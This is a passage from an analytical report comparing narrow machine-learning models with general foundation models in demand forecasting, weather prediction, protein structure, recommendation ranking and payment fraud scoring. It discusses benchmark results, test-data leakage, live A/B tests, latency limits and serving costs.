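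Retailers forecast demand to decide how much stock each shop needs. In 2020 the M5 competition tested forecasting methods on Walmart's sales, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos describe in *M5 accuracy competition* (2022). Teams had to forecast daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores for the next 28 days.

The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, used LightGBM, a library for gradient-boosted trees. The student trained 220 models, each on data from one store or part of a store, and averaged six of them for each forecast. The winning forecasts had 22.4% less error than those of the best standard method, exponential smoothing, which averages past sales with the most weight on recent days. Most of the other leading methods that Makridakis and colleagues could examine also used LightGBM.

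However, the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by an average of 40% on Walmart's total sales but by only about 3% on individual products, whose sales are erratic. Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat exponential smoothing. Boosted trees evidently needed a skilled team to perform well, so an average LightGBM model is a poor guide to what a good forecasting department can achieve.

### How a pretrained model forecasts an unseen series

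A time-series foundation model is a network trained on millions of series from many fields so that it can forecast a new series without further training. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from Amazon, with 120 million parameters. An electricity company that wanted to forecast tomorrow's hourly demand would give the model past demand, past temperatures and tomorrow's temperature forecast.

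The program first puts each series on a common scale and shrinks extreme values. It then cuts the series into patches of 16 hours and turns each patch into an embedding. Some layers of the network compare patches within one series, which can detect daily and weekly patterns. Others compare different series at the same point in time, which can detect the link between cold weather and demand. The parameters don't change, so any information the model uses about this company's customers has to come from the history supplied with the request.

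The model forecasts 21 quantiles of demand for each future hour. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the level that demand should stay below 90% of the time. Training minimises the loss *q*·max(*z* − *ẑ*, 0) + (1 − *q*)·max(*ẑ* − *z*, 0), where *z* is the true value and *ẑ* the forecast for quantile *q*. At *q* = 0.9, a forecast that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so training pushes the forecast up towards the 0.9 quantile. The electricity company can then keep enough power in reserve for days of unusually high demand as well as average days.

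Google's TimesFM-3 works in much the same way. It has 330 million parameters, and its training data contain more than a trillion time points, according to Jain and Sen's *TimesFM-3* (2026).

Chronos-2 accepts at most 8,192 past values per series, or 341 days of hourly data, so a forecast for a cold week in January can't draw on the previous January. A local model (trained on the company's own data) could learn from ten winters. Ansari and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with a longer history or switching to coarser data in such cases.

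### Results on fev-bench and GIFT-Eval

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 forecasting tasks from seven fields, including shop sales and electricity load. In 46 of them, the model also receives related information, such as prices or temperatures. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks, most of which involve a single series. Both benchmarks use a skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratio of the model's error to the error from repeating the last season's values.

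Ansari and colleagues retrained the local models for every test period. The runtimes below include that training.

| Model | Type | fev-bench, single forecast | fev-bench, quantiles | Median runtime on fev-bench, seconds | GIFT-Eval, single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 | 30.2% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 30.3% | 42.3% | 1.9 | 29.5% |
| CatBoost | Local, trees | 23.7% | 23.0% | 29.3 | – |
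| LightGBM | Local, trees | 21.7% | 21.0% | 3.0 | – |
| TFT | Local, neural network | 20.5% | 32.2% | 827.2 | 8.5% |
| Statistical ensemble | Local | 15.7% | 20.2% | 148.6 | −52.6% |

On fev-bench, Chronos-2's errors were about 15% smaller than those of CatBoost, the best local model for single forecasts, and Chronos-2 took much less work. On GIFT-Eval, its lead over TimesFM-2.5 could be due to chance.

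The pretrained models have moved on since. *TimesFM-3* claims the best average rank among pretrained models on both benchmarks. *TabPFN-3.5* gives an outside view of fev-bench in September 2026, with TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 in the top five places out of 29. (TabPFN-3.5 itself, a model for business tables, came sixth.)

The comparison may have been unfair to the local models. The statistician Rob Hyndman, who co-wrote a standard forecasting textbook, complains that developers often compare foundation models with badly implemented classical methods. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) accepts that the new models make forecasting easier to set up, but not that anyone has shown them to be more accurate in general. The statistical ensemble's score in the table fits his complaint. The ensemble combines three methods that scored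 −7.4%, −9.0% and −21.2% on GIFT-Eval by themselves. Combining forecasts rarely makes them that much worse, so some of those runs may have gone wrong.

The tree models on fev-bench are more credible because Ansari and colleagues tuned how each one rescaled and used past values. But they chose many of the input columns by rule of thumb and built nothing like the M5 winner's 220 models. Several of these researchers also helped create fev-bench.

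Specialist models can still outperform general ones where they have a lot of relevant data. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on river flow at 1,582 places in Germany, giving it the recorded weather for the year it had to predict. The score was 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *y* is the actual flow, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average flow, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Chronos-2 had a median score of 0.68, compared with 0.90 for an ensemble of neural networks trained on German rivers. After fine-tuning on the same 30 years of data, Chronos-2 matched the ensemble. But without any fine-tuning, it forecast respiratory infections in Europe about as well as a combination of expert forecasts one week ahead, and better at longer range.

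### Test data in the training set

A pretrained model's test score is too high if its training data included the answers. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, checked 401 datasets against 22 models and found that 94% had been used to train at least one of them. Overlaps between training and test data are hard to spot because people rename, rescale and recombine public datasets. One set of electricity records appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in another. In documented cases where test data had leaked into training, test scores improved by more than 50%.

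Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on German share prices from early 2020 has learned the shape of the Covid crash, which will help it "forecast" American share prices for the same weeks even if the American prices are removed from its training data.

Developers take some precautions against leakage. Google trained TimesFM-3 without the datasets in GIFT-Eval's training collection that overlap with fev-bench, according to Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*. This exclusion addresses only direct leakage.

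*Chronos-2*, by Ansari and colleagues, provides better evidence because it reports results for a version of the model trained entirely on artificial series, which can't contain the test data or the Covid crash. Before the final stage of training, this version scored 32.9% for single forecasts on fev-bench, compared with 35.2% for the normal version at the same stage and only 23.7% for CatBoost. So leakage can't explain most of Chronos-2's lead over the local models, although it could easily affect the order of the pretrained ones. On tsfm-ai's *Future-only ranking*, whose name implies that it uses only data from after the models' release, Chronos-2 is fifth of 47 and a version of Toto-2.0 is first. The ranking's makers are not identified, so it deserves limited weight.

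A company can avoid most of these problems by testing on its own records. Hyndman recommends repeatedly hiding the most recent stretch of data, forecasting it, and comparing the full costs as well as the errors.

### Learned weather models

A conventional weather model calculates how air, heat and moisture move from the laws of physics. A learned model instead estimates the next state of the atmosphere from examples. Most of the examples come from ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 gives temperature, wind and other quantities at regular points around the globe, including places without measurements.

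The best-documented learned model in daily use is AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. In simplified form, *x*(*t* + 6h) = *f*(*x*(*t*)), where *x* is the state of the atmosphere and *f* is the network. Each result becomes the input to the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of weather models during the South Asian monsoon, ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, then fine-tuned it on the atmospheric states from which ECMWF starts its own forecasts.

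ECMWF put AIFS into regular operation on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beat IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. A version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). The current release, AIFS v2, went live on 12 May 2026, the same day ECMWF upgraded IFS. Its new outputs include ocean waves, more land-surface conditions and extra levels of the stratosphere (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). In tests described in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), a version with waves had about 10% less error in wave height than ECMWF's operational wave forecasts, which amounts to roughly an extra day of warning.

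*Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, says AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy of conventional systems. That figure presumably leaves out training. It also can't include the physics-based work behind each forecast, because learned models get their starting conditions from conventional systems, as *AIFS* (2024) explains. When ECMWF upgraded IFS, its physics-based model, it had to fine-tune AIFS on data from the new version. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* shows that AIFS v2 looked worse than its predecessor on some temperature forecasts when each started from its own generation of IFS data, but better when both started from the new data. ECMWF still runs both IFS and AIFS.

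### Weakness on extremes

The single-forecast version of AIFS learned by minimising squared error, which favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm has an even chance of bringing 100 km/h winds to a town or missing it and leaving 20 km/h winds, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 60 km/h. That forecast is wrong in both cases and might not trigger a warning.

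The 51-member version was trained on a different score, the continuous ranked probability score, which is E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|. Here *X* and *X*′ are two randomly chosen forecasts, *y* is the actual outcome, and a lower score is better. Suppose the outcome is either 100 or 20 km/h. If every forecast is 60 km/h, the score is 40. If half the forecasts are 100 and half are 20, the score is 40 − 20 = 20. This training therefore rewards forecasts that include the dangerous outcome. ECMWF says NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have adopted the approach for their own models.

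It may not fix the problem of weather more extreme than anything in the training data. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model still beat three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. AIFS was not in that comparison. NOAA, the American weather agency, put its own learned global models into operation in December 2025 and reported similarly mixed results, with better forecasts of hurricane tracks but worse forecasts of hurricane intensity. Ordinary days dominate average scores, so a model can have better averages on nearly every measure and still be worse on the few days when people most need a forecast.

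### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had worked on this problem for decades because a protein's shape largely determines what it does, and measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months.

The main test of AlphaFold 2 was CASP14, a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, which prevented the direct leakage that affects forecasting benchmarks. John Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) Some predictions were poor despite the low median, and some proteins have flexible parts with no single shape to predict. AlphaFold 2 also gives a confidence score for each part of the protein, so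 a biologist can see which parts to check.

### Many uses, one kind of output

These models have many uses, but each produces only one kind of output. A biologist can use AlphaFold's structures to study a disease or look for a place where a drug might bind, but the model always returns a structure. Chronos-2 can forecast ice cream sales, flu cases or server traffic, but it always returns numbers for future dates. Meyer and colleagues similarly write that time-series models transfer to new series but, unlike language models, not to new kinds of problem.

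Forecasting foundation models are also smaller than their name might suggest. Chronos-2 can run on a cheap laptop, and it differs from LightGBM mainly in who trains it and how often, not in size. If Walmart replaced the M5 winner's 220 models with Chronos-2, it would no longer have to train a forecaster for each store, but this would be another case of adaptation to a domain.

### Language models as users of these models

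Direct comparisons with language models are scarce. None of the 20 models compared with Chronos-2 on fev-bench is a language model. In 2024, Mingtian Tan and colleagues examined three forecasting methods built around pretrained language models. When they removed the language model or replaced it with a simple layer, accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Those language models were already old and small in 2024, so the result doesn't show how well a current one would forecast from a prompt.

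Language models are unlikely to replace specialized weather models because forecasts contain so many numbers. The version of AIFS described in *MAUSAM* produces 89 quantities at each of about 540,000 points, or 48 million numbers for every six hours of forecast. To write out a ten-day forecast as text, a language model would need to produce nearly two billion numbers.

Calling the specialised model as a tool is much easier. Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model* describes a version of TimesFM built into BigQuery, Google's database service, where a user can get a forecast with a single function. A language model that can write database queries can call the same function, and Google also packages it as a tool for AI agents. A shop manager could ask an assistant what would happen to sales if a promotion started a week earlier. The assistant would change the promotion dates and request a new forecast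 from a model that accepts those dates as input, such as Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3.

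## Live experiments in recommendation and ad ranking

Several large companies have replaced chains of narrow recommendation models with one larger model and measured the effect on their own users. The new models' designs are based on those of language models, and YouTube's began as a language model. But in production, each one only picks items from one company's catalogue, so most of these experiments show one kind of narrow model replacing another.

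### A ranking cascade

A music app has to choose a few tracks from a catalogue of millions in a fraction of a second. Running the best model on every track would take far too long, so engineers build a ranking cascade, a chain of models that cuts millions of candidates to a short ordered list in stages. The early models are fast and rough, and the later ones use more computation on each candidate.

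*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026) describes how Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, selects tracks for an endless personal feed. More than 15 candidate generators together propose about 10,000 tracks. One might look for tracks that resemble the listener's recent favourites, for example, while another fetches new releases. A pre-ranking model cuts the 10,000 to 3,000, then a separate ranking model orders those 3,000, and the listener hears the top-ranked tracks.

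Cascades are convenient because engineers can improve one stage without rebuilding the others. But an item that an early stage discards never reaches the final ranker, even if that ranker would have scored it highly. Cascades can also waste computing resources. Moving and storing data took up more than half of the resources that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used to serve recommendations, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

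### Semantic identifiers

A generative recommender replaces some or all of these stages with a network that generates the identifiers of recommended items token by token, as a language model generates text. Giving every video its own token would require a vocabulary of billions, so engineers give each video a semantic identifier, a short sequence of codes computed from its content. Similar videos tend to share their first codes.

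Kuaishou's OneRec starts with a vision-language model that takes in a video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames. Further training moves the embeddings of videos that appeal to the same people closer together. OneRec then converts each embedding into codes at three levels, each with its own list of reference points (a codebook). At level *l*, it picks the point nearest to *r_l*, the part of the embedding left over from earlier levels, using *s_l* = argmin_k |*r_l* − *c_{l,k}*|. It then subtracts that point to get the remainder for the next level, *r_{l+1}* = *r_l* − *c_{l,s_l}*.

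Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (5.2, 2.9). The nearest first-level point is (4, 4), which has code 7, and subtracting it leaves (1.2, −1.1). The nearest second-level point is (1, −1), code 3, which leaves (0.2, −0.1). If the nearest third-level point is (0.2, 0), code 9, the identifier is 7-3-9. The three points add up to (5.2, 3.0), which is close to the original (5.2, 2.9).

In *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026), Yi, Lin and colleagues describe the system they built for Alibaba's wholesale site 1688. It has four codebooks of 512 codes each, and these 2,048 codes can form 512⁴ identifiers, or about 69 billion.

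To make a recommendation, the network reads the user's history *h* and estimates the probability of each identifier one code at a time, P(*s*₁, …, *s_L* | *h*) = ∏ P(*s_l* | *h*, *s*₁, …, *s_{l−1}*). Beam search keeps only the most probable partial identifiers at each step. Gryphon-v2, the Yandex model, also rules out any code that doesn't lead to a real track, and it finishes with 1,024 identifiers. Some tracks share an identifier, so these yield up to 1,200 tracks. A small module inside the same network then ranks the tracks. Lipkina and colleagues trained this module by distillation from a much larger recommendation model that needed too much computation to run for every listener.

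Beam search has a weakness similar to the cascade's, because an item is lost if its first code drops out of the beam. In *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, Xiao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined about 7.6 million ads at Kuaishou. For 29% of them, the second-nearest first-level point was at most about 5% farther away than the nearest, so the choice of first code was nearly arbitrary. Giving each ad several identifiers with different first codes raised revenue by 0.58% in a live test.

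### What a live test measures

In a randomised live test, a company randomly assigns users to a group that gets the new system or a control group that keeps the old one. The groups differ only by chance and in which system they get, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance must come from the new system. Companies usually report the relative lift, which is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the control group's average.

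Detecting a small lift requires many users. Suppose 30% of users are active on a given day and a new model raises that share by 1.41%, to about 30.4%. The typical chance difference between two groups of *n* users is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *p* = 0.3. Each group therefore needs roughly 250,000 users for a gap that large to arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Small companies can't run such an experiment, which is one reason nearly all the published evidence comes from very large platforms.

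Live tests matter because logs contain people's reactions only to items the old system showed them, which can favour that system. When Lipkina and colleagues tested models on pairs of tracks from Yandex's logs, weighting each pair by how differently listeners had responded, Gryphon-v2 put 58.9% in the right order and the existing ranker 61.4%. Gryphon-v2 still won the live test. The comparison on logs was also uneven because Gryphon-v2 had been trained on two weeks of data and the existing ranker on a year.

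A live test measures the effect of everything that differs between the groups. In the Yandex experiment, Gryphon-v2 received updates from recent listening every ten minutes. Lipkina and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these updates from that of the new design.

### Results by what each model replaced

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, has tried replacing different parts of its cascades. *TGR* (2026) describes a new final ranker, CCFormer, and a generative model, BARGE, that supplies extra candidates. *OneRanker* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad model that takes over retrieval (finding candidates) and pre-ranking. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at YouTube of a generative model as a source of extra candidates.

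| System | Company | What it replaced | Live test | Reported lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon-v2 | Yandex Music | The whole cascade | 8% of users in each group | Active users +1.41% |
| OneRec | Kuaishou | Retrieval and ranking | About 25% of requests | Time in app +0.54% (main app), +1.24% (Lite app) |
| OneRanker | Tencent, ads | Retrieval and pre-ranking | 5%, 20%, then 80% of traffic | Sales value from main class of ads +1.34%, +0.64%, +0.35% |
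| CCFormer | Tencent, video | Final ranking | One of five live tests | Click-through rate +3.57% |
| BARGE | Tencent, media | Nothing; added as one retrieval channel | 6% of traffic, two weeks | Click-through rate +0.60% |
| PLUM | YouTube | Nothing in the test; added candidates | Control group got extra candidates from the old model | Engaged users +0.07% (long videos), +0.28% (Shorts) |
| HERO | Alibaba's 1688 | An earlier generative model | Three equal groups, 15 days | Sales value +3.4%; +25.3% over a traditional recommender |
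| GR4AD-X | Kuaishou, ads | An earlier generative model, GR4AD | Additions tested one after another | Revenue +3.07% |

Gryphon-v2 is the clearest case of a single model doing the work of an entire cascade. In its test at Yandex, the share of tracks that listeners left unfinished fell by 9.65%, and listening time rose by 1.62%. But the test was short and covered one feed, without search. Lipkina and colleagues did not measure whether listeners heard a narrower range of artists. They may have, since Yi and colleagues found that a related way of training generative recommenders pushes them towards items that are already popular. Listeners might enjoy a feed of popular tracks for a few weeks but be bored with it after a year, which a short test would not detect.

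OneRec is the most important case if its cost figure is right. Kuaishou puts its running cost at 10.6% of the old pipeline's, partly because OneRec spends less on moving data between stages. It also uses more of its processors' theoretical capacity, 28.8% when serving recommendations compared with 11.2% for the old ranking model. Nobody outside Kuaishou can check the total, and OneRec handled a quarter of requests in the main feeds at the time. If the saving is real, the cascade's survival elsewhere would be due more to the difficulty of replacing it than to any cost advantage.

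Tencent's OneRanker shows how unstable these lifts can be. Its headline lift of 1.34% comes from the first phase, on 5% of traffic, and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.16% to 2.52%. With that much noise, a measured lift must be at least about 1.2% to be statistically significant, so a true lift of 0.5% would look more than twice as large whenever it reached significance. As expected, the measured lift fell to 0.64% and then 0.35% as the traffic grew and the estimates became more precise. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to "traffic coverage effects". After the full launch, they kept 5% of traffic on the old system and measured a gain of 2%, but they give no interval for it, and an estimate from a group that small would again be noisy.

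Ads add another complication, because an advertiser with a fixed daily budget can't spend the same money in both groups. If a new model attracts more of the budget, the control group may get less, which exaggerates the difference between them. Sun and colleagues also published less favorable results. Total sales value rose significantly in only one of the three phases, and costs rose in all of them. They don't claim to replace cascades outright. Tencent's final ranking system stayed in place, and the system that OneRanker displaced already used a generative model for retrieval.

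BARGE changed even less of the cascade. For each request it generates 50 identifiers and uses each one to look up ten similar items, and the usual pre-ranking and ranking models then sort the results. Users clicked on 9.93% of the BARGE items they saw, compared with 8.70% for the best of three existing channels. BARGE's gains grew after the full launch. The *TGR* report suggests that the later stages had scored unfamiliar items too low until data came in on how people responded to those items. A short test may therefore understate a new model's value as well as overstate it.

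### Weak baselines and missing failures

HERO's 25.3% gain in sales value is much larger than the other gains in the table, but the paper doesn't describe the traditional recommender it was measured against. The live test, in September and October 2026, also had a group with 1688's existing generative recommender, and HERO's sales value was only 3.4% higher than that group's (95% interval 0.8% to 6.1%). The existing generative recommender must therefore have been about 21% ahead of the traditional one already (1.253/1.034 ≈ 1.21).

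Even that 21% may come more from a weak baseline than from generating identifiers. Yi and colleagues used recorded data from the 1688 site to compare HERO with SASRec, a well-known conventional model that ranks items directly. On 56.4% of page views, SASRec's top 240 items included something the user clicked, against 58.2% for HERO. This crude measure ignores prices, so it can't be converted into sales. Still, a 25% gap would be surprising if the traditional system on the live site had been as good as SASRec.

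PLUM's test had a much fairer control. Adding candidates from any decent model might help, so the test gave the control group the same number of extra candidates from YouTube's best existing retrieval model. The lifts were modest. Clicks on panels of Shorts, YouTube's short videos, rose by 4.96%, but the number of engaged users rose by only 0.28%. For long videos, the figures were 0.76% and 0.07%. With gaps this large between measures, a company could easily make its results look more impressive by choosing the measure after the test.

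All eight systems improved their main measure, which would be unlikely in a fair sample of experiments. In GR4AD-X, an extreme example, Xiao and colleagues list eight successive additions to their ad model, each of which raised revenue by between 0.21 and 0.58 percentage points. They give no margins of error and mention no additions that failed. Some probably did fail, because engineers at large platforms test many ideas, but they have little reason to write papers about the ones they drop. If a company tried to replace its cascade and gave up, that would be valuable evidence that narrow models persist, but the company probably wouldn't publish it.

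Employees of the company being tested wrote or co-wrote each of the seven papers, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without the company's users. That is a good reason to discount the size of the gains, since a company might exaggerate them in a paper. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the gains exist, because several of these companies then put the models into regular service, and a company is less likely to knowingly deploy a worse system. Tencent gave OneRanker all the traffic for the stages it replaced, and YouTube uses PLUM on several of its main surfaces.

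### How YouTube adapted a language model

PLUM (He et al.) is the strongest case for general-purpose models in this group because it starts from a pretrained language model in Google's Gemini 1.5 family. It first computes a semantic identifier for each video from the video's content, and is trained to give similar identifiers to videos that people often watch together.

They then added the codes to the language model's vocabulary and continued its training on about 260 billion tokens. Half the examples came from people's watch histories. The other half linked each video's codes to text such as its title, description and speech transcript, so that the model could connect the codes with the video's content. After this stage the model could still write ordinary text.

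Finally, they fine-tuned it to predict the codes of the next video a user clicked on, choosing training examples that reflected a satisfying view rather than just a click. The prompt can hold roughly the last 100 videos a person watched. The model uses beam search to produce candidates in production, and fewer than 5% of the identifiers it generates match no real video.

To find out how much the language model contributed, He and colleagues trained four versions of the same network. They scored each by recall at 10, the share of cases in which the video the user watched next was among that version's ten suggestions.

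| Training on YouTube data | Random starting parameters | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Continued training, then fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Starting from a language model helped in both rows, but by only 0.01 after continued training on YouTube's data. Continued training added 0.08 to the randomly initialised network. That network, which had never learned from general text, thus came very close to the full system and beat the language model that skipped continued training.

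The networks in the bottom row had more training in total, so some of their advantage may come from the amount of training rather than the kind of data. He and colleagues give no margin of error for the scores, and a difference of 0.01 could be partly luck. They suspect that the language model helps either because it understands text or because it has learned to process sequences in general, but they didn't test which. A larger or newer language model might contribute more.

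He and colleagues say that off-the-shelf language models show a "persistent performance gap" in recommendation, even on small public datasets. They cite a 2024 study, and language models have improved greatly since then, but their explanation is less dated. Developers of language models don't train them on YouTube's viewing records, so a model could excel at mathematics and still fail to predict what people watch after a video on bicycle repair.

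### Language-model designs without general-purpose models

In these experiments, the architecture of language models is more common than general-purpose models. The recommenders use transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and predict tokens in sequence. Several are also trained with distillation or rewards, as language models are. But He and colleagues note that most work on generative recommendation trains the networks from scratch, and a network trained only on listening histories and track codes can't answer a question about music.

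The networks are also small by the standards of current language models. PLUM has about 4.2 billion parameters but uses only about 900 million of them for each token. The Kuaishou ad model that Xiao and colleagues started from has 160 million. When they enlarged it to 500 million, revenue rose by 0.53%, but the system could handle only a third as many requests per second. Other changes, such as adding information about users and giving the model a bigger memory for ad codes, raised revenue more and slowed the system much less.

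Learning to predict the next token, as language models do, wasn't enough for ads either. It teaches a model which ads people tend to respond to, but Kuaishou wants the ads with the highest expected revenue. Before Xiao and colleagues added training and search methods aimed at revenue, only about 2% of the ten most valuable ads for a request were also among the model's ten most probable. Afterwards the overlap was about 30%. Adjusting the model this way makes it more specialised, since another company would define a valuable recommendation differently.

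General-purpose models help prepare the data. Before any listener opens the app, Yandex uses Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, images and sound, to extract features from each track, and then computes the track's identifier. OneRec similarly uses a vision-language model on videos.

If Yandex moved the whole feed to Gryphon-v2, one narrow model would replace more than 15 generators and two rankers. In Drexler's comparison of services to tiles, one larger tile would replace a cluster of small ones and cover the same area.

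None of these live tests compared a well-tuned cascade with a general-purpose language model that chose from a list of tracks using the listening history. Such a comparison would strengthen the case for absorption. Without it, the tests can't show how large the gap would be with a current model.

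## Latency and serving cost

A general-purpose model could judge card payments as accurately as a narrow one and still be too slow or too expensive to use. Tight deadlines rule out models that write long answers but still allow very large models. Cost matters most for jobs with many millions of cases.

### Latency, tail latency and throughput

Latency is the time between a request and the response. An average can hide long delays, so engineers also measure tail latency, the latency of the slowest requests. The usual measure is P99, the time within which 99% of requests finish. Suppose a fraud model answers 98% of requests in 20 milliseconds and the other 2% in two seconds. Its average latency is about 60 milliseconds, but its P99 is two seconds. At 10,000 payments a second, 200 customers would face that delay every second.

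Throughput is the number of requests a system handles per second. Raising it often increases latency, because processors work most efficiently on many requests at once, and the earliest requests have to wait for the others to arrive.

*DIRECTOR* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that puts short videos into their final order at Kuaishou. In stress tests, the system had to handle about 20,000 requests a second with a P99 latency of at most 30 milliseconds. The old model picked videos one after another. The new model fills all the positions at once, and it met the same limits with 66.7% less machine capacity. Language models can read a prompt in parallel, but like the old model, they normally produce their output in sequence, one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a 50-token explanation takes half a second.

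### Time budgets

When a web page with space for an ad loads, an ad exchange asks several companies for bids. Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering* gives a typical deadline of 80 to 1,000 milliseconds, including network travel time. At least 85% of a bidder's responses must arrive in time, and Google throttles bidders that don't consistently meet this threshold.

Security Boulevard's *Fraud Prevention Is a Latency Game* (2026) gives 50 to 100 milliseconds as the usual time budget for an entire online payment decision, including authentication, data lookup and scoring. Stripe, a payment company, says in *How we built it* that its fraud system assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds. Mastercard (2024) claimed less than 50 milliseconds for a product marketed as generative AI, while another Mastercard page gives an average of 100 to 120 milliseconds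 for scoring risk in the cloud. The two Mastercard figures may cover different products or different parts of the process.

These budgets are tight partly because every payment passes through the same software. A Stripe engineer writes in LeadDev (2025) that the company's "charge path" handled over $1.4 trillion in 2024 and that fraud models must not slow it down. But a shopper already waiting for a texted code would probably tolerate another second, so the limit is partly a commercial choice.

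Factory control has much shorter deadlines. The European standards body ETSI (2024) lists requirements for industrial 5G networks. Motion control, such as coordinating the moving parts of a machine, needs a new message every 0.5, 1 or 2 milliseconds. Closed-loop process control, which repeatedly measures and corrects something like temperature, needs one at intervals of 10 milliseconds or longer. These figures cover communication and exclude a model's computing time.

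A distant data centre can't meet the shortest of these deadlines, however much language models improve. Light takes half a millisecond to travel about 100 kilometres through optical fibre, so a data centre more than 50 kilometres away couldn't receive a measurement and reply in time. A general model would have to run on site or set targets for a simpler local controller. But for monitoring a plant's equipment, the same standard allows 100 milliseconds to a minute between messages, which is enough time for many general models.

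### The cost of reading every payment

Suppose a payment network handles 10,000 payments a second and sends a 500-token description of each to a general model. The model then processes 5 million input tokens a second. At $2 per million tokens, the input alone costs $10 a second, or $864,000 a day.

The example is hypothetical, but its scale and price are realistic. Mastercard's 143 billion transactions a year average about 4,500 a second. In late September 2026, OpenAI listed its mid-range model, GPT-6 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the same price for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. The daily bill would be $43,200 with the small GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million, and $4.3 million with the flagship GPT-6 Astra, at $10.

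Output from GPT-6 Sol costs $10 per million tokens. A one-token verdict on each payment would add $8,640 a day, but a 200-token explanation would add $1.7 million a day and almost certainly miss the deadline. Some models can't give a quick verdict. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and users can't turn this off.

A fraud model with 500 decision trees does far less work. If each tree asks ten yes-or-no questions, scoring a payment takes 5,000 comparisons and about 500 additions. Meta puts the computation of leading language models at around 10 billion operations per token, so reading 500 tokens takes about 5 trillion operations, some 900 million times as many as the trees need. (Meta's figure is only an order of magnitude, and it would imply about five billion active parameters, which seems low for the largest models.)

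Educative, which sells programming courses, says boosted trees score a case in one to five milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At five milliseconds each, 10,000 payments a second would keep 50 processor cores busy. If a core costs five cents an hour, that is $60 a day, or about one fourteen-thousandth of the bill for GPT-6 Sol. This leaves out the engineers' salaries and the software that looks up each customer's history. These probably cost far more than the cores, so the ratio between the total costs is probably much smaller.

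A large network could also pay less than list prices by running an open general model on its own hardware. If the model needed 10 billion operations per token, processing 5 million tokens a second would take about 140 processors, each running at 35% of a peak speed of a quadrillion operations a second. At $3 an hour each, the processors would cost roughly $10,000 a day, not counting spare capacity for busy periods.

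The $864,000 a day could still be worth paying, because it comes to a tenth of a cent per payment. Stripe says that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the network would spend $1 per fraudulent payment. If an average fraud cost $100, GPT-6 Sol would pay for itself by preventing one more fraud in every 100. A stronger objection than cost is that nobody seems to have shown that a language model would prevent that extra fraud within 100 milliseconds, and a better narrow model might do so for less.

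### Break-even volume

Whether a general or a narrow model is cheaper for a given job depends on the number of documents, *N*. Let *g* be the cost per document of the general model, *n* the running cost per document of the narrow one, and *F* the extra fixed cost of building the narrow one, including labelling, training and testing. The total costs are equal when *gN* = *F* + *nN*, so the break-even volume is *N* = *F*/(*g* − *n*).

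Processing a document with 2,000 input tokens and a 200-token answer costs $0.006 on GPT-6 Sol. If a narrow model costs $100,000 to build and almost nothing to run, it breaks even after about 17 million documents. A platform that processes a million documents a day would break even in 17 days. A company that receives 1,000 invoices a day would need 46 years, so it would do better to pay $6 a day for the general model.

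Low-volume jobs therefore tend to go to general models, even when a narrow one would be somewhat more accurate. Maintenance strengthens this tendency, because if an engineer's time on the narrow model costs $50,000 a year, the company must process over 8 million documents a year to cover that.

However, errors can matter more than either model's running cost. If the general model makes one extra mistake per hundred documents and each mistake takes $1 of staff time to fix, the narrow model saves another cent per document. The break-even volume then falls to about 6 million documents.

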